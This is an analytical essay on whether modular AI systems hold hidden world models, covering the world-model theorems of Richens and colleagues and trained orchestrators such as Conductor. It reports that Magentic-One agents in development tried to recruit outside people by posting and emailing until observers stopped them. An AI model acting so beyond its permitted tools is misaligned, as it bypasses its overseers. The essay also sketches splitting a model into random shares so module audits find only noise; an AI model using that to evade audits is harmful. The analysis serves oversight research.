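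The booklet holds a rule, since it implies how the plane's safety margin will change if the crew flies slower at a given weight and wing setting. But it doesn't give the plane's weight today. The display gives the weight but no speeds. The crew combines the two by turning to the card for that weight, and the bugs preserve the result. The pilots may remember the speeds as well, but they don't have to. Hutchins argues that the bugs are part of the process by which the cockpit remembers, and that they don't improve the pilots' own memories. He calls this process a memory because the crew creates a record inside the system, saves it and later uses it to organise what they do.

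Hutchins based his account on an airline's operations manual and on more than 100 flights that he observed from the cockpit. It is a deliberately simplified description rather than an experiment. It shows that someone could study each pilot's memory carefully and still miss information that guides the landing. But pilots understand a great deal about flying, so the case doesn't show that parts without such understanding would work together equally well.

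### Who combines the parts?

Searle thought that people too readily attribute knowledge to their tools. He suggested that we say an automatic door knows when to open because we extend our own purposes to the things we make. A similar suspicion applies to the grid and the coins, since in both examples somebody outside the system read the two modules and combined their contents, and perhaps that reader did the modelling.

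*Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2016) shows that a group's distributed knowledge is not always what its members would learn by pooling their information, though people often explain it that way. Suppose a group includes a route solver and a notice writer, and the route solver knows that "the bridge is out of service and the notice writer does not know it". The group then has distributed knowledge of this statement, but the notice writer can never know it, because it becomes false as soon as the notice writer learns about the bridge. Ågotnes and Wáng suggest that distributed knowledge is better understood as what someone outside the group would know if they had access to everything the members know.

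A separate operator describes what is true after the members have shared everything. For plain facts about the world, its rules imply that what a group knows distributively is what each member would know after sharing. Distributed knowledge and knowledge after sharing can differ on statements about what the members themselves know. Such statements belong to a self-model, so an outside observer may work out things about a system's parts that the parts could not learn by exchanging messages.

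An outside reader cannot extract information that the parts together do not contain, but can add knowledge of their own, and how much they add depends on the case. Somebody who already knows that long waits annoy people can predict annoyance from a bare timetable, but then the model of people is in the reader's head. With the coins, the reader adds very little. There are sixteen ways to turn two coin results into a 0 or a 1, so telling the reader which one to use takes at most 4 bits. Over a thousand pairs of tosses, the modules supply 1,000 bits about Y. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require the readout from a single network to be simple, and the same requirement works for several modules.

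A simple readout shows that the information is present, but the system may still be unable to use it. If nothing in the planner receives both the complaints and the bus records, an analyst at city hall could find out which route makes passengers angry, but the planner could not adjust its notices to that route. For a distributed model to affect what a system does, something inside the system must combine the parts and act on the result. The cockpit meets this condition because the crew combines the weight with the card and then flies by the bugs. Boyd and colleagues' grid also meets it, because the third transducer takes in both positions and returns a reward that depends on them, whereas two modules that held the row and the column with nothing to combine them would not.

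A system can meet this condition even if the component that combines the parts does not hold the model itself. Suppose that component only computes XOR. Tested alone, it returns the right answer for any two inputs but contains no information about how any particular coins landed. It produces Y only when the other modules send it their results. An auditor could therefore test all three components separately and find Y in none of them, even though the system computes Y and acts on it.

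The part that combines the information need not be a module. On a staircase with a light switch at each end, the light depends on whether the two switches are in the same position, and the wiring combines those positions. In a composite AI system, a few lines of connecting code could do this, and tests that cover only the modules would leave that code out. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh similarly draw the boundary of a cognitive process by how its elements work together rather than where they are.

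Connected parts can't always combine their information. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (2025) discusses agents who can each rule out a different possibility but may lack the language to tell each other so. The planner's forecaster could have a similar limitation, since its activations might distinguish an angry crowd from an ordinary one while its output is only an arrival time. The direction of the messages matters too. In an example from *Permissible Knowledge Pooling* (2024), what servers and a customer end up knowing depends on who sends information to whom. Ågotnes and Wáng add that several small exchanges can have a different result from one exchange among everyone. If the forecaster and the solver share what they have with each other, and the solver and the notice writer then do the same, the notice writer ends up with information from all three, but the forecaster gets nothing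 from the notice writer.

Experiments can test whether a system acts on the combined result by changing the information and observing the output. Even if it doesn't, its operators or an intruder could join the records and use them to predict people's behavior. The connections can also change. If the planner's orchestrator has permission to fetch any record, it could join the complaints and the bus records even if it has never done so.

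## Does competence at many tasks require a model somewhere in the system?

The coin and cockpit examples show that a system can hold a model that none of its parts holds, but they don't settle whether a capable system must hold one. If good performance requires a model of the environment, then anyone who builds a capable system from modules without models has also built a model, whether or not they can find it.

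### Regulators and reactive robots

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. By this good regulator theorem, a planner that ran a city's buses well would have to be a model of the city. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem proves only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to a given state with the same action every time. Conant and Ashby interpret this rule as a model, but the rule could assign the same action to every state. If running the same timetable every day kept the city most predictable, that timetable would count as a model of the city, although it wouldn't help anyone forecast the traffic. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth had discussed the theorem's weakness in 2021.

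Rodney Brooks argued the opposite in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). He held that a robot that keeps looking at the world and reacting to it doesn't need to store a description of it, and that all intelligent behaviour could arise from such loops of perception and action. Richens and colleagues concede that later work largely supported him, since engineers have trained agents for a wide range of tasks without giving them an explicit predictor. Zhu takes a middle position, writing that learning to act doesn't require an explicit model, but that acting well often requires an agent to capture some of the environment's dynamics implicitly. The theorem of Richens and colleagues shows that, for one class of agents, acting well always requires this.

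### What the agent has to be able to do

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the current state, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), do not change over time.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these goals in sequences and as alternatives. In their example, a maintenance robot can meet its goal either by repairing a machine, getting the right result at every step, or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

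The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time, so the difficulty of the goal itself doesn't count against the agent. The theorem assumes that the agent always takes the same action given the same history and goal. It doesn't assume that the agent was trained or built in a particular way, or that its preferences are rational.

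An agent's policy is the rule that maps its history and goal to an action. Suppose an agent's failure rate is at most δ on every goal up to depth n. Its policy alone then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

### Reading a probability off a choice

The proof is a procedure for extracting these estimates. Imagine an idealised version of the transit planner, and a tester who wants to know the probability that a bus held at the harbour meets the ferry. The true value is 0.3. The tester offers the planner a choice of two goals, each covering ten tries:

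- the low goal, for which the planner's first action must be "hold", and the held bus must then meet the ferry at most k times;
- the high goal, for which the first action must be "release", and the held bus must then meet the ferry more than k times.

The planner's first action shows which goal it has picked. After each try it has to get a bus back to the harbour and hold it again. Because it can always do this eventually, its chance of success depends on only one unknown, the probability of 0.3. The binomial distribution gives the chances:

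| k | Chance of the low goal | Chance of the high goal | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | release |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | release |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | hold |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | hold |

The tester raises k one step at a time. With ten tries, an optimal planner switches from "release" to "hold" when k reaches 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10, or 0.3. In general, the planner switches when k reaches the median number of successes, which is always close to the number of tries multiplied by P.

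A less competent planner may switch too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may pick the worse goal whenever that goal is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This is true at k = 2 and k = 3, so the switch could come at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. With a failure rate of 0.1, the planner can't make either mistake.

More tries make the estimate more accurate but also make the goal deeper. Each try adds two sub-goals, holding the bus at the harbour and getting the required result, and the first action adds one more. A goal with 25 tries therefore has a depth of 51. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error at that depth is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. At a depth of 501, or 250 tries, it is at most √(0.5/450), or about 0.033.

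The formula has two consequences for safety. First, an agent's choices can reveal a lot even if it fails often. If it succeeded only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals of depth 501, its choices would still give a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. Second, a competent agent may know little about rare events. For P = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.007 at depth 501, but at depth 51 it is about 0.021, twice the probability itself. A planner could therefore meet the bound at depth 51 without knowing that one notice in a hundred causes a panic.

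The agent doesn't have to be good at every goal, either. The theorem is stated for all goals up to depth n, but Richens and colleagues note that the proof uses only n of them, all either-or goals like those above.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. For the extraction, they used a simplified procedure that compares the chance of getting an outcome many times in a row with the chance of avoiding it many times in a row.

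With 500 steps of experience, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for goals of depth 10 and 0.155 for goals of depth 600. With 10,000 steps, it was 0.066 and 0.031. Deeper goals therefore reduced the error much more when the agents had more experience. At every depth and amount of experience, the agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption and makes its guarantee empty. The procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model, apparently because the agents did well enough on average.

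Each agent in this experiment learned an explicit model and planned with it. The extraction procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment supports the claim that a model can be recovered from behaviour. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one through training. The evidence here that such an agent does acquire one is the proof.

Richens and colleagues think their result is good for safety, because overseers could extract the most accurate models from the agents that are best at long tasks, and so perhaps the most dangerous. The result is less welcome to anyone who hoped, like Kumar and Garrabrant, to leave out a dangerous kind of knowledge. A system that is competent at varied enough tasks in an environment that includes people must have some of that knowledge.

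### From one agent to many modules

A composite system also has a policy, because it maps a history and a goal to an action, whatever happens inside it. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem holds regardless of an agent's architecture, but they do not discuss systems made of modules, so applying it to such systems is an inference, though a short one. If the assembled system meets the bound, its policy determines the transition probabilities, even if no module could meet the bound alone.

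For example, in a small invented world, a van moves between four places, and at each place it can take the main road or the back road. Floods and roadworks sometimes turn it back.

| From | Main road leads to | Back road leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | market 0.9, depot 0.1 | harbour 0.6, depot 0.4 |
| Market | hospital 0.5, depot 0.5 | depot 1 |
| Harbour | hospital 0.8, depot 0.2 | market 1 |
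| Hospital | depot 1 | harbour 1 |

Four modules each hold one row of this table. A loop of ordinary code queries them and chains their outputs into plans. Suppose the van is at the depot and has to be at the hospital after two moves. The loop queries the depot's module for where each road leads, then queries the modules for the market and the harbour about the next move. Starting on the main road succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and starting on the back road with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the loop selects the back road. The depot's module could not have made this choice, since it has no information about how to get to the hospital. The loop contains no information about the roads, and the same code would plan for a different town if it were connected to four other modules.

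If the loop plans far enough ahead, this system achieves every goal as often as possible. The theorem then applies at any depth, and the van's choices determine all 32 probabilities (four places × two roads × four destinations). Each module holds a piece of the world model, so the model is fragmented.

We can also hide the pieces by replacing each module with a pair. For every probability in the module's row, one member of the pair holds a random whole number from 0 to 100. The other holds that number plus the probability in per cent, minus 101 if the sum is over 100. Either number alone is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100, whatever the road is like. The loop recovers the probability by subtracting the first number from the second and adding 101 if the result is negative. The van drives exactly as before, so the theorem still guarantees a model, but tests of single modules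 would now find only noise.

This is a serious problem for the argument that a system is safe because its modules lack models. If an assembled system can achieve long and varied goals in an environment, it must have a model of that environment, even if tests found none in its modules. But the theorem covers only the environment in which the goals are set. If all the transit planner's goals concern the positions of buses, its competence implies only a model of buses. The theorem would imply a model of humans only if the environment's states included how passengers react and the planner were good at bringing about many different reactions. A planner with targets for complaints comes closer to meeting these conditions than one that only shortens waits.

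The theorem also implies that a system has part of a self-model, because the recovered probabilities describe what happens after each of the system's own actions. It does not imply that the system represents its own existence.

A policy can contain a model that the agent never plans with. Suppose somebody worked out in advance the van's best action for every history and goal, and stored the answers in a table. Looking up an answer involves no planning, but a tester could extract the road probabilities from the table by asking either-or questions. The theorem also doesn't specify where the model is. If the loop read the four rows from a file, the file would count as part of the agent only if the tester had drawn the system's boundary to include it.

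A failed extraction doesn't prove that a system lacks a model. An agent may have an accurate model of its environment but plan badly, and the procedure could then miss the model. Richens and colleagues suggest that probes of the agent's activations might still find it.

### Tasks that need less

A second theorem in the same paper covers what Richens and colleagues call myopic agents, which pursue only outcomes that come directly after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy doesn't constrain any single transition probability. For example, if all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value from 0 to 1.

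A myopic agent needs only a ranking of its options. Suppose the planner's notice writer only has to choose the notice most likely to prevent complaints the next morning. It needs to know which notice works best, but not how well any of them works. Such a ranking is still enough to pick the notice on a list that manipulates passengers most. A system can therefore lack a world model in the theorem's sense and still do some of the harm that the absence of a model should prevent.

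Brooks's position also partly holds. A robot that looks and then reacts may do very well if each action needs to be right only for the next moment. This strategy fails on the either-or goals because the agent's first action commits it to one of them before it has seen how any of the tries turn out. It can't work out which goal to choose by looking at the world unless it already knows something about how the world behaves.

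Narrow systems, which pursue one goal over a long time, fall between the myopic agent and the general one. The 2025 theorem does not cover them. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an agent whose reward depends on the state it is in. If there are n states and m actions, and the observer starts out considering all environments equally likely, then an optimal policy for almost any such reward contains n log m bits of information about the environment. Intuitively, the agent has to pick the right one of m actions in every state. For the van, this comes to 4 bits, one for the choice of road at each of four places. For the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, it is about 46 bits, although a full description needs 2,000 probabilities.

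According to a post explaining *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, the goals in the 2025 theorem are unusual in requiring the agent to attempt transitions between every pair of states many times. Maximising a reward is a more conventional goal, and a system can often do it without full information about the world. The post describes its result as an upper bound on the model that an observer could deduce from the agent's actions. The system may contain more information about the world than its actions reveal, as the planner's notice writer probably does after training on so much text.

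An agent needs to know more to adapt to a changed environment than to achieve new goals in the same one. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. Suppose crowding at a stop and complaints about the stop always rise together. The planner can predict both without knowing whether the crowds cause the complaints, and that is enough for any goal in the city as it is. If the city removes the crowds by some new means, the planner needs to know whether they caused the complaints to predict whether the complaints will stop.

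### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem applies only to agents that always give the same answer to the same input and see the whole state of their environment. The first requirement rules out many systems that contain language models, which usually pick their words partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements.

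For an agent that chooses at random, the tester looks for the point at which the agent becomes more likely to pick the low goal than the high one. With N tries, and L as the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ), the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives about 0.189 with 25 tries and 0.046 with 250. These bounds are weaker than the 0.105 and 0.033 for agents that don't choose at random, but an agent that does must still know its environment. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the low and the high goal would succeed half of the time, whatever the probabilities, without knowing anything.

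The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even none of it. Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive. It holds because the goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually return to the right state and take the right action, even without observing anything. The only decision that matters is its first, and for that it has to know which goal is more likely to be achieved.

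Cifuentes states two conditions on which the result depends. First, the goals must refer to the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. If they referred to what the agent observes, it would not need to know the underlying world. Second, slow success must count as much as fast success, or the result might be false. The transit planner would probably meet neither condition. It receives complaints but cannot see annoyance, and a goal about complaints would not require it to model the annoyance behind them. The city also wants its buses today, so slow success would count for less.

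Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The either-or goals in the original proof contain many alternatives, since five successes in ten tries, for example, can occur in 252 orders. His version offers the agent just two sequences, getting the outcome on every one of r tries or avoiding it on every one of s tries. For agents that don't choose at random, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n, faster than the general bound in the original theorem. The simpler goals make the premise easier to meet, so the theorem covers more systems.

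### A model in patches

The closest thing to a published criticism of the 2025 theorem comes from Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*. They argue that real agents do not have a single failure rate. An agent that completes tasks on websites may depend on a few crucial steps, such as logging in, and be very bad at many things its tasks never require. We can then learn almost nothing about what it does well from a guarantee based on its worst failure.

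They support this with a proof about agents that consider only the current state and the goal. If such an agent is even slightly worse than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, it will exceed that rate on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. Small shortfalls multiply over repeated steps. An agent that does a step 99% as well as possible will succeed less than 1% as often as the best agent on a goal that requires the step 500 times in a row. This doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which fixes the depth in advance. But the theorem is most informative for deep goals, where an imperfect agent is least likely to meet the theorem's premise.

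Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. They test the agent on goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. If the agent passes, the error of the recovered probability is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

At P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, this is about 0.043, compared with 0.105 from the earlier formula. But the second term doesn't shrink as goals get deeper, and by n = 501 the two formulas give nearly the same result. The new bound is therefore better mainly for shallower goals or very low failure rates.

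In an experiment with a maze of 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent got the key and opened the door by near-optimal routes, but it often went round in circles when it had to write on the paper. Like the agents of Richens and colleagues, the agent planned with an explicit model learned from experience, so this experiment also does not show what happens in agents without one.

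To decide whether a transition passes, an auditor using this method must already know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. That is feasible for doors in a simulated maze. It is much harder for passengers' reactions to a notice, where the system's estimates may be more accurate than the auditor's.

Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent fails at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would have counted as competent. A tester who only watches the agent and assumes that it is competent could end up with this false model. Extraction therefore works best for the parts of the environment that the agent handles well, and a composite system may handle different parts well because of different modules. Lu and colleagues leave the case of several agents with complementary knowledge to future work, but they suggest that such agents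 could share what they know about certified transitions and so plan over a larger part of the world than any of them could alone, as the van's four modules do.

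## Can the component that assigns the work hold the model?

If a system that is good at long and varied tasks must contain a model of its environment, the orchestrator is the obvious place to look for that model. The orchestrator can be fixed code, a small router that has learned from outcomes which module to use, or a general language model that plans. These can hold very different amounts of information about the world.

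### Fixed code

The loop that planned the van's journeys contained nothing about roads, but orchestrating code often contains more than that. Suppose the transit planner's code has a rule that if a closure affects a school route for more than two days, the notice goes out three days early. The programmer wrote it because parents had complained about late notices, so the rule came from the programmer's human model. The rule itself isn't a human model, because it specifies an action and contains no forecast. Someone who read only the rule couldn't tell whether it was meant to prevent complaints or to comply with a law.

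Suppose the code estimates the number of complaints from the length of the closure and the number of pupils, and sends the notice early if the estimate passes fifty. That formula is a small model of people, since it predicts what they will do. An auditor can find it by reading the code, and it stays the same until somebody edits it. A very large set of plain action rules could also amount to a model, since a complete table of the van's best actions would reveal the road probabilities, but a few dozen handwritten branches reveal very little of this sort of information.

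Handwritten rules are also rigid. *SkillFlow* (2026) observes that orchestration still relies heavily on hand-defined skills and actions, and becomes more brittle when the modules' capabilities change. This is one reason to train the orchestrator instead.

### A router trained on outcomes

A router can learn from a reward for final success. Let q(m, x) be the probability that the system gets input x right if the router sends it to module m. Let π(m | x) be the probability that the router does so, and P(x) the share of inputs that are x. The average reward is

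Σₓ P(x) Σₘ π(m | x) q(m, x)

The reward is highest when every input goes to the module with the highest q. The router never receives the values of q, but if training works, it keeps changes that raise the reward, and these bring the router's choices closer to the best module for each input.

For example, suppose the city has two notice writers, and half of its notices are short signs and half are long explanations of detours. The success rates are:

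| | Short signs | Detours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Writer B | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Better writer for each | 90% | 80% | 85% |

A router that ignores the input can't do better than 70%. To reach 85%, it has to distinguish the two kinds of notice and match each to the right writer. It then has a partial model of the tasks and a partial model of the system's own parts, which is a piece of a self-model. If success is measured by how few complaints a notice draws, the router has also learned something about which notices passengers accept. But like the myopic agents in the previous section, it needs only a ranking.

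*E³-Orch* (2026) describes a training method that makes this explicit. It updates only the orchestrator and treats the other modules as part of the environment. Since those modules belong to the composite system, what the orchestrator learns about its environment is partly information about the system itself.

*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, describes the smallest of the recent trained orchestrators. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters reads the question and the conversation so far. The system discards the text this model produces and uses a single layer of about 10,000 weights to turn one of the small model's internal states into ten scores, seven for choosing among larger language models and three for choosing a role. A "thinker" plans, a "worker" solves and a "verifier" checks. The chosen model's answer joins the conversation, and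 the cycle repeats until a verifier accepts the solution or five turns have passed.

The only training signal was whether the final answer was right. Xu and colleagues repeatedly made altered copies of the router, ran them on problems, and averaged the copies, giving more weight to the successful ones. They adjusted fewer than 20,000 parameters. A reward for success doesn't guarantee that a router learns anything useful. When they used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm instead, the router kept choosing almost evenly among the seven models.

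Trinity averaged 70.4% on four benchmarks covering programming, mathematics, general knowledge and general reasoning. When it sent every query to GPT-5 and chose only the roles, it averaged 66.0%, so choosing between models added about 4.5 points.

Xu and colleagues found that a linear classifier could tell perfectly from the router's internal states which of the four benchmarks a question came from. This is weak evidence of a rich model, because a programming problem and a multiple-choice question look different on the page. By their figures, a fixed rule that used GPT-5 for programming and general knowledge, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the other two benchmarks, would have averaged about 69.1%. That rule would get about 3.1 of the router's 4.5 points from the benchmark's identity alone. Assigning one of seven models to each of four benchmarks takes only 4 × log₂ 7, or about 11 bits.

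The comparison favours the rule a little, because the rule picks the best model for each benchmark with hindsight. But on general reasoning, always using Gemini would have beaten Trinity by 43.0% to 40.7%. The results are therefore mostly what you would expect from a router that had learned roughly which model suits which kind of problem. Trinity also equalled or beat every individual model on four benchmarks it had not trained on, generally by small margins, so what it learned also applied beyond the training benchmarks.

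Trinity is relevant to Ngo's doubt that the component in charge of many services could stay small. Its router is far smaller than the models it directs, and Xu and colleagues argue that a coordinator need not be as capable as the models it coordinates. However, the router assigns much of the planning to whichever large model it picks as thinker, and it manages at most five turns, whereas Ngo was concerned with long and complex plans. The router also contains a language model trained on general text, so an auditor can't infer from its tiny trainable part that it lacks information about people.

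### A language model that plans

If the orchestrator is a general language model, the premise that no component has a world model is usually false. Like the transit planner's notice writer, the orchestrator has learned from text full of events and people's reactions, and the designers chose a language model because planning uses that information. Showing that the other modules are narrow therefore isn't enough to support the safety claim. There is also no need to look for a distributed model, because the orchestrator already models a good deal of the world.

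Magentic-One, which Microsoft released in 2024, is a well-documented early example. Its orchestrator directs four other modules, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024, *Magentic-One*). In the standard version, the language model GPT-4o powers every module except the one that runs code. The orchestrator keeps two written records. One is a task ledger, which it starts by listing the facts it has, the facts to look up, the facts to work out, and its educated guesses. The orchestrator then reads a description of each module and writes a plan that assigns the steps.

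After that, the orchestrator fills in a progress ledger before each step, recording whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which module should act next, and what instruction to give that module. A counter goes up when the team loops or stalls. If the count exceeds two, the orchestrator works out what went wrong, revises the facts, guesses and plan, and starts again. The counter is fixed code in a system run by a language model, and its threshold reflects the designers' judgement of how many setbacks to expect from a good plan.

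If the transit planner worked this way, its task ledger for the bridge closure might include the fact that the bridge is shut until Friday and the guess that passengers will blame the drivers. The fact is part of a state representation. The guess predicts what people will believe, so it is part of a human model that an auditor can read. But the ledger contains only what the orchestrator wrote down. The information behind the guess remains in the language model, which could use it for many other predictions that never appear in the ledger.

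The system's information about its own parts is easier to locate. According to *AgentX* (2025), which compares several such designs, Magentic-One's orchestrator has access to the other modules only through their descriptions. Part of the system's model of itself is therefore text that its developers wrote.

Fourney and colleagues tested the ledgers by substituting a simple orchestrator that only picked which module went next. Performance on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions for AI assistants, fell by 31%. The substitution also removed the planning, the detection of loops and the explicit instructions, so the loss of the ledgers can't explain the whole drop. Removing modules one at a time lowered performance by 21% to 39%. In some of these runs, the remaining modules compensated for the missing one. Without the modules that write and run code, for example, the file reader read a program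 and predicted its output. The system could evidently reassign work when its parts changed, within a single task and without retraining.

In a handful of other incidents during development, the system tried to recruit human help by posting on social media, emailing textbook authors or, once, drafting a freedom of information request to a government body. These attempts failed because the system lacked the necessary tools or because human observers stopped it. They show a system of file readers and web browsers, with no module assigned to deal with people, acting on the information that people can supply answers and may do so if asked. Fourney and colleagues attribute the attempts to the agents as a group, so the incidents don't show that the orchestrator in particular had the idea.

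Later systems still keep a written record. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the orchestrator fills in a progress ledger every round and needs the user's approval for a new plan. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, uses a stricter ledger that represents the state of the system itself. Its four fields are an identifier, a task description, the module responsible and its progress, and automatic checks make sure that every open task has an owner.

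### Training a language model to orchestrate

A language model may contain a lot of information about the world and still choose badly among the modules it directs. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) showed this by asking two models not trained as orchestrators to solve hard questions at the lowest cost, with four language models to call on. GPT-5 called itself or its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, in 98% of cases. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, sent 73% of its calls to GPT-5. In a larger test, GPT-5 with only basic tools such as web search scored 35.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Its score fell to 21.2% when it could also delegate to other models.

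Su and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B for the job. The reward was zero if the task failed, and otherwise depended on cost, speed and how well the choice of tools matched the user's preferences. The trained model, Orchestrator-8B, scored 37.1% on the same exam. Averaged over this exam and a second benchmark, it cost about 9 cents per question, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5 with basic tools.

When the reward includes cost, the orchestrator has to learn more than a ranking of the models, because the best choice depends on how much more often the expensive model succeeds. Su and colleagues also varied the prices during training. In principle, a tester could do the same and estimate the models' relative success rates from the price at which the orchestrator switches between them, much as either-or goals revealed the chance of meeting the ferry.

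The preference part of the reward requires some information about people. In one example, a company employee has confidential files and plenty of computing power, and wants to avoid outside services. The orchestrator should favour local search and models that the company can run itself. Orchestrator-8B followed such preferences better than any of the untrained models. However, language models wrote the preferences and stated them in the request, so this is a weak test of whether the model can infer what real users want.

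Sakana AI's Conductor shows more clearly what an orchestrator learns about its modules. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 960 problems. For each problem, the Conductor writes a workflow of up to five steps, specifying which model does each step, what instruction it gets, and whether it sees the earlier answers. A workflow earned a reward of 1 if the final answer was right, 0.5 if it was wrong, and 0 if the workflow couldn't be parsed.

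The prompt identified the seven models only by number, such as "Model 0", so the Conductor couldn't use prior knowledge of GPT-5 or Claude. It had to learn their strengths from the reward, with some help from four sample workflows in its prompt that had worked in earlier training runs. On programming problems, it learned to use Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to plan and GPT-5 to write the final code. This worked better than the workflows it had tried early in training with GPT-5 as the planner.

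On three benchmarks outside its training, the Conductor averaged 72.9%, compared with 68.6% for GPT-5 alone. When Nielsen and colleagues sent every step of its workflows to GPT-5, the average was 69.8%, so most of the improvement came from using different models. They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini as untrained conductors. Both did worse on average than the trained one, partly because they assigned too much competition programming to Claude and too much of another kind of coding to GPT-5, which is weak at it. GPT-5's model of itself thus overestimated its ability at that kind of coding, even though GPT-5 has far more general knowledge than the Conductor.

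A 3-billion-parameter Conductor ended up choosing the same models in the same proportions as the larger version, but it wrote worse instructions for them and scored lower. Learning which module to use evidently takes less capacity than learning what to tell it. Sometimes the Conductor delegated its own job by asking Gemini to devise the subtasks and direct the other models. In those cases, an auditor who tested only the Conductor would miss the component that did the planning.

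### Surface rules or a model of the modules?

An orchestrator could get good results from a rule such as "send programming to Model 2". Giving it modules it has never used is one way to test whether it has learned more than such rules. Su and colleagues did this with Orchestrator-8B, and it still did better than the untrained orchestrators, scoring 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam against 17.8% for the next best. But it received a written description of each new model, which another language model wrote after seeing the new model attempt ten tasks. The test shows that Orchestrator-8B can use these descriptions, which contained much of the information about the modules. Swapping the descriptions of two models would show how far its choices depended on them.

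*SkillOrchestra* (2026) writes this information down from the start. Its orchestrator consults a handbook that lists the skills each kind of task requires and profiles every agent's competence and cost. The system clearly has a model of its own modules, because anyone can read the handbook.

*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) tested the Conductor with four unfamiliar models, and its average score over eight benchmarks fell from 44.0% to 40.9%, almost exactly the score of the best single model. A rival system that separates planning from the choice of model fell by only 1.3 points, so the new models can't easily explain the whole drop. This suggests that what the Conductor learned was tied to particular models. It doesn't show that the Conductor had learned only surface rules, because even an accurate representation of the original seven models would be of little use with four new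 ones.

Changing the skill of a familiar module would be more informative. Suppose the city replaces writer B with a version that is bad at detours but still as good at signs. Without feedback, the router will keep sending detours to B, however good its model of the old B was. With feedback, a router that has a model of B's skills should send detours elsewhere but otherwise use B as before. A router that merely tries another module after any failure would move the signs too.

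In the nearest published experiment, Nielsen and colleagues let the Conductor see the final answer from its first workflow and then write a second workflow. On the kind of coding at which GPT-5 is weak, the Conductor shifted work from GPT-5 to Claude and Gemini, and the score rose from 37.8% to 40.0%. They interpret this as the Conductor adapting to GPT-5's poor performance, but a habit of trying different models the second time could produce the same shift. GPT-5's skill also had not changed between the two attempts.

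A search found no experiments that change a known module's skill and track the orchestrator's choices, though some may exist. Some designs would probably fail such a test because they lack feedback. *Maestro* (2026), for instance, trains its orchestrator on a fixed dataset and leaves learning after deployment to future work.

A simpler test would leave the modules unchanged. Researchers could take questions from a single benchmark, so that the orchestrator can't choose a model by the type of problem, and check whether it sends questions to a model that can solve them more often than if every question went to the same model. They would need only the orchestrator's choices and every model's answers to those questions.

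## Can the model lie in what the modules pass to each other?

An auditor could test every module, including the orchestrator, and find nothing about today's passengers even though the system has a model of them. Some of the information may exist only in the messages that modules send each other while the system runs.

### A state that no module keeps

Suppose that none of the transit planner's modules keeps anything after it returns its output. They share one short note about the bridge closure, which each module reads, adds to and passes on. One morning the note grows in three steps:

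- At 7:00 the route solver diverts the harbour bus and adds "harbour bus 12 minutes late until 10:00".
- At 7:05 the notice writer reads this, changes the signs and adds "signs at harbour stops show 12 minutes".
- At 7:30 the arrival forecaster finds heavy traffic on the detour and adds "harbour bus now 20 minutes late".

The note now implies that passengers who trust the signs expect their bus eight minutes too early. No module wrote that down, and none has kept the entries it follows from. But when the orchestrator next runs the notice writer, that module can infer it from the note and open the notice with an apology.

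Let m be the note before a step, x the new input, and f the fixed rule by which a module turns them into the next note, m′:

m′ = f(m, x)

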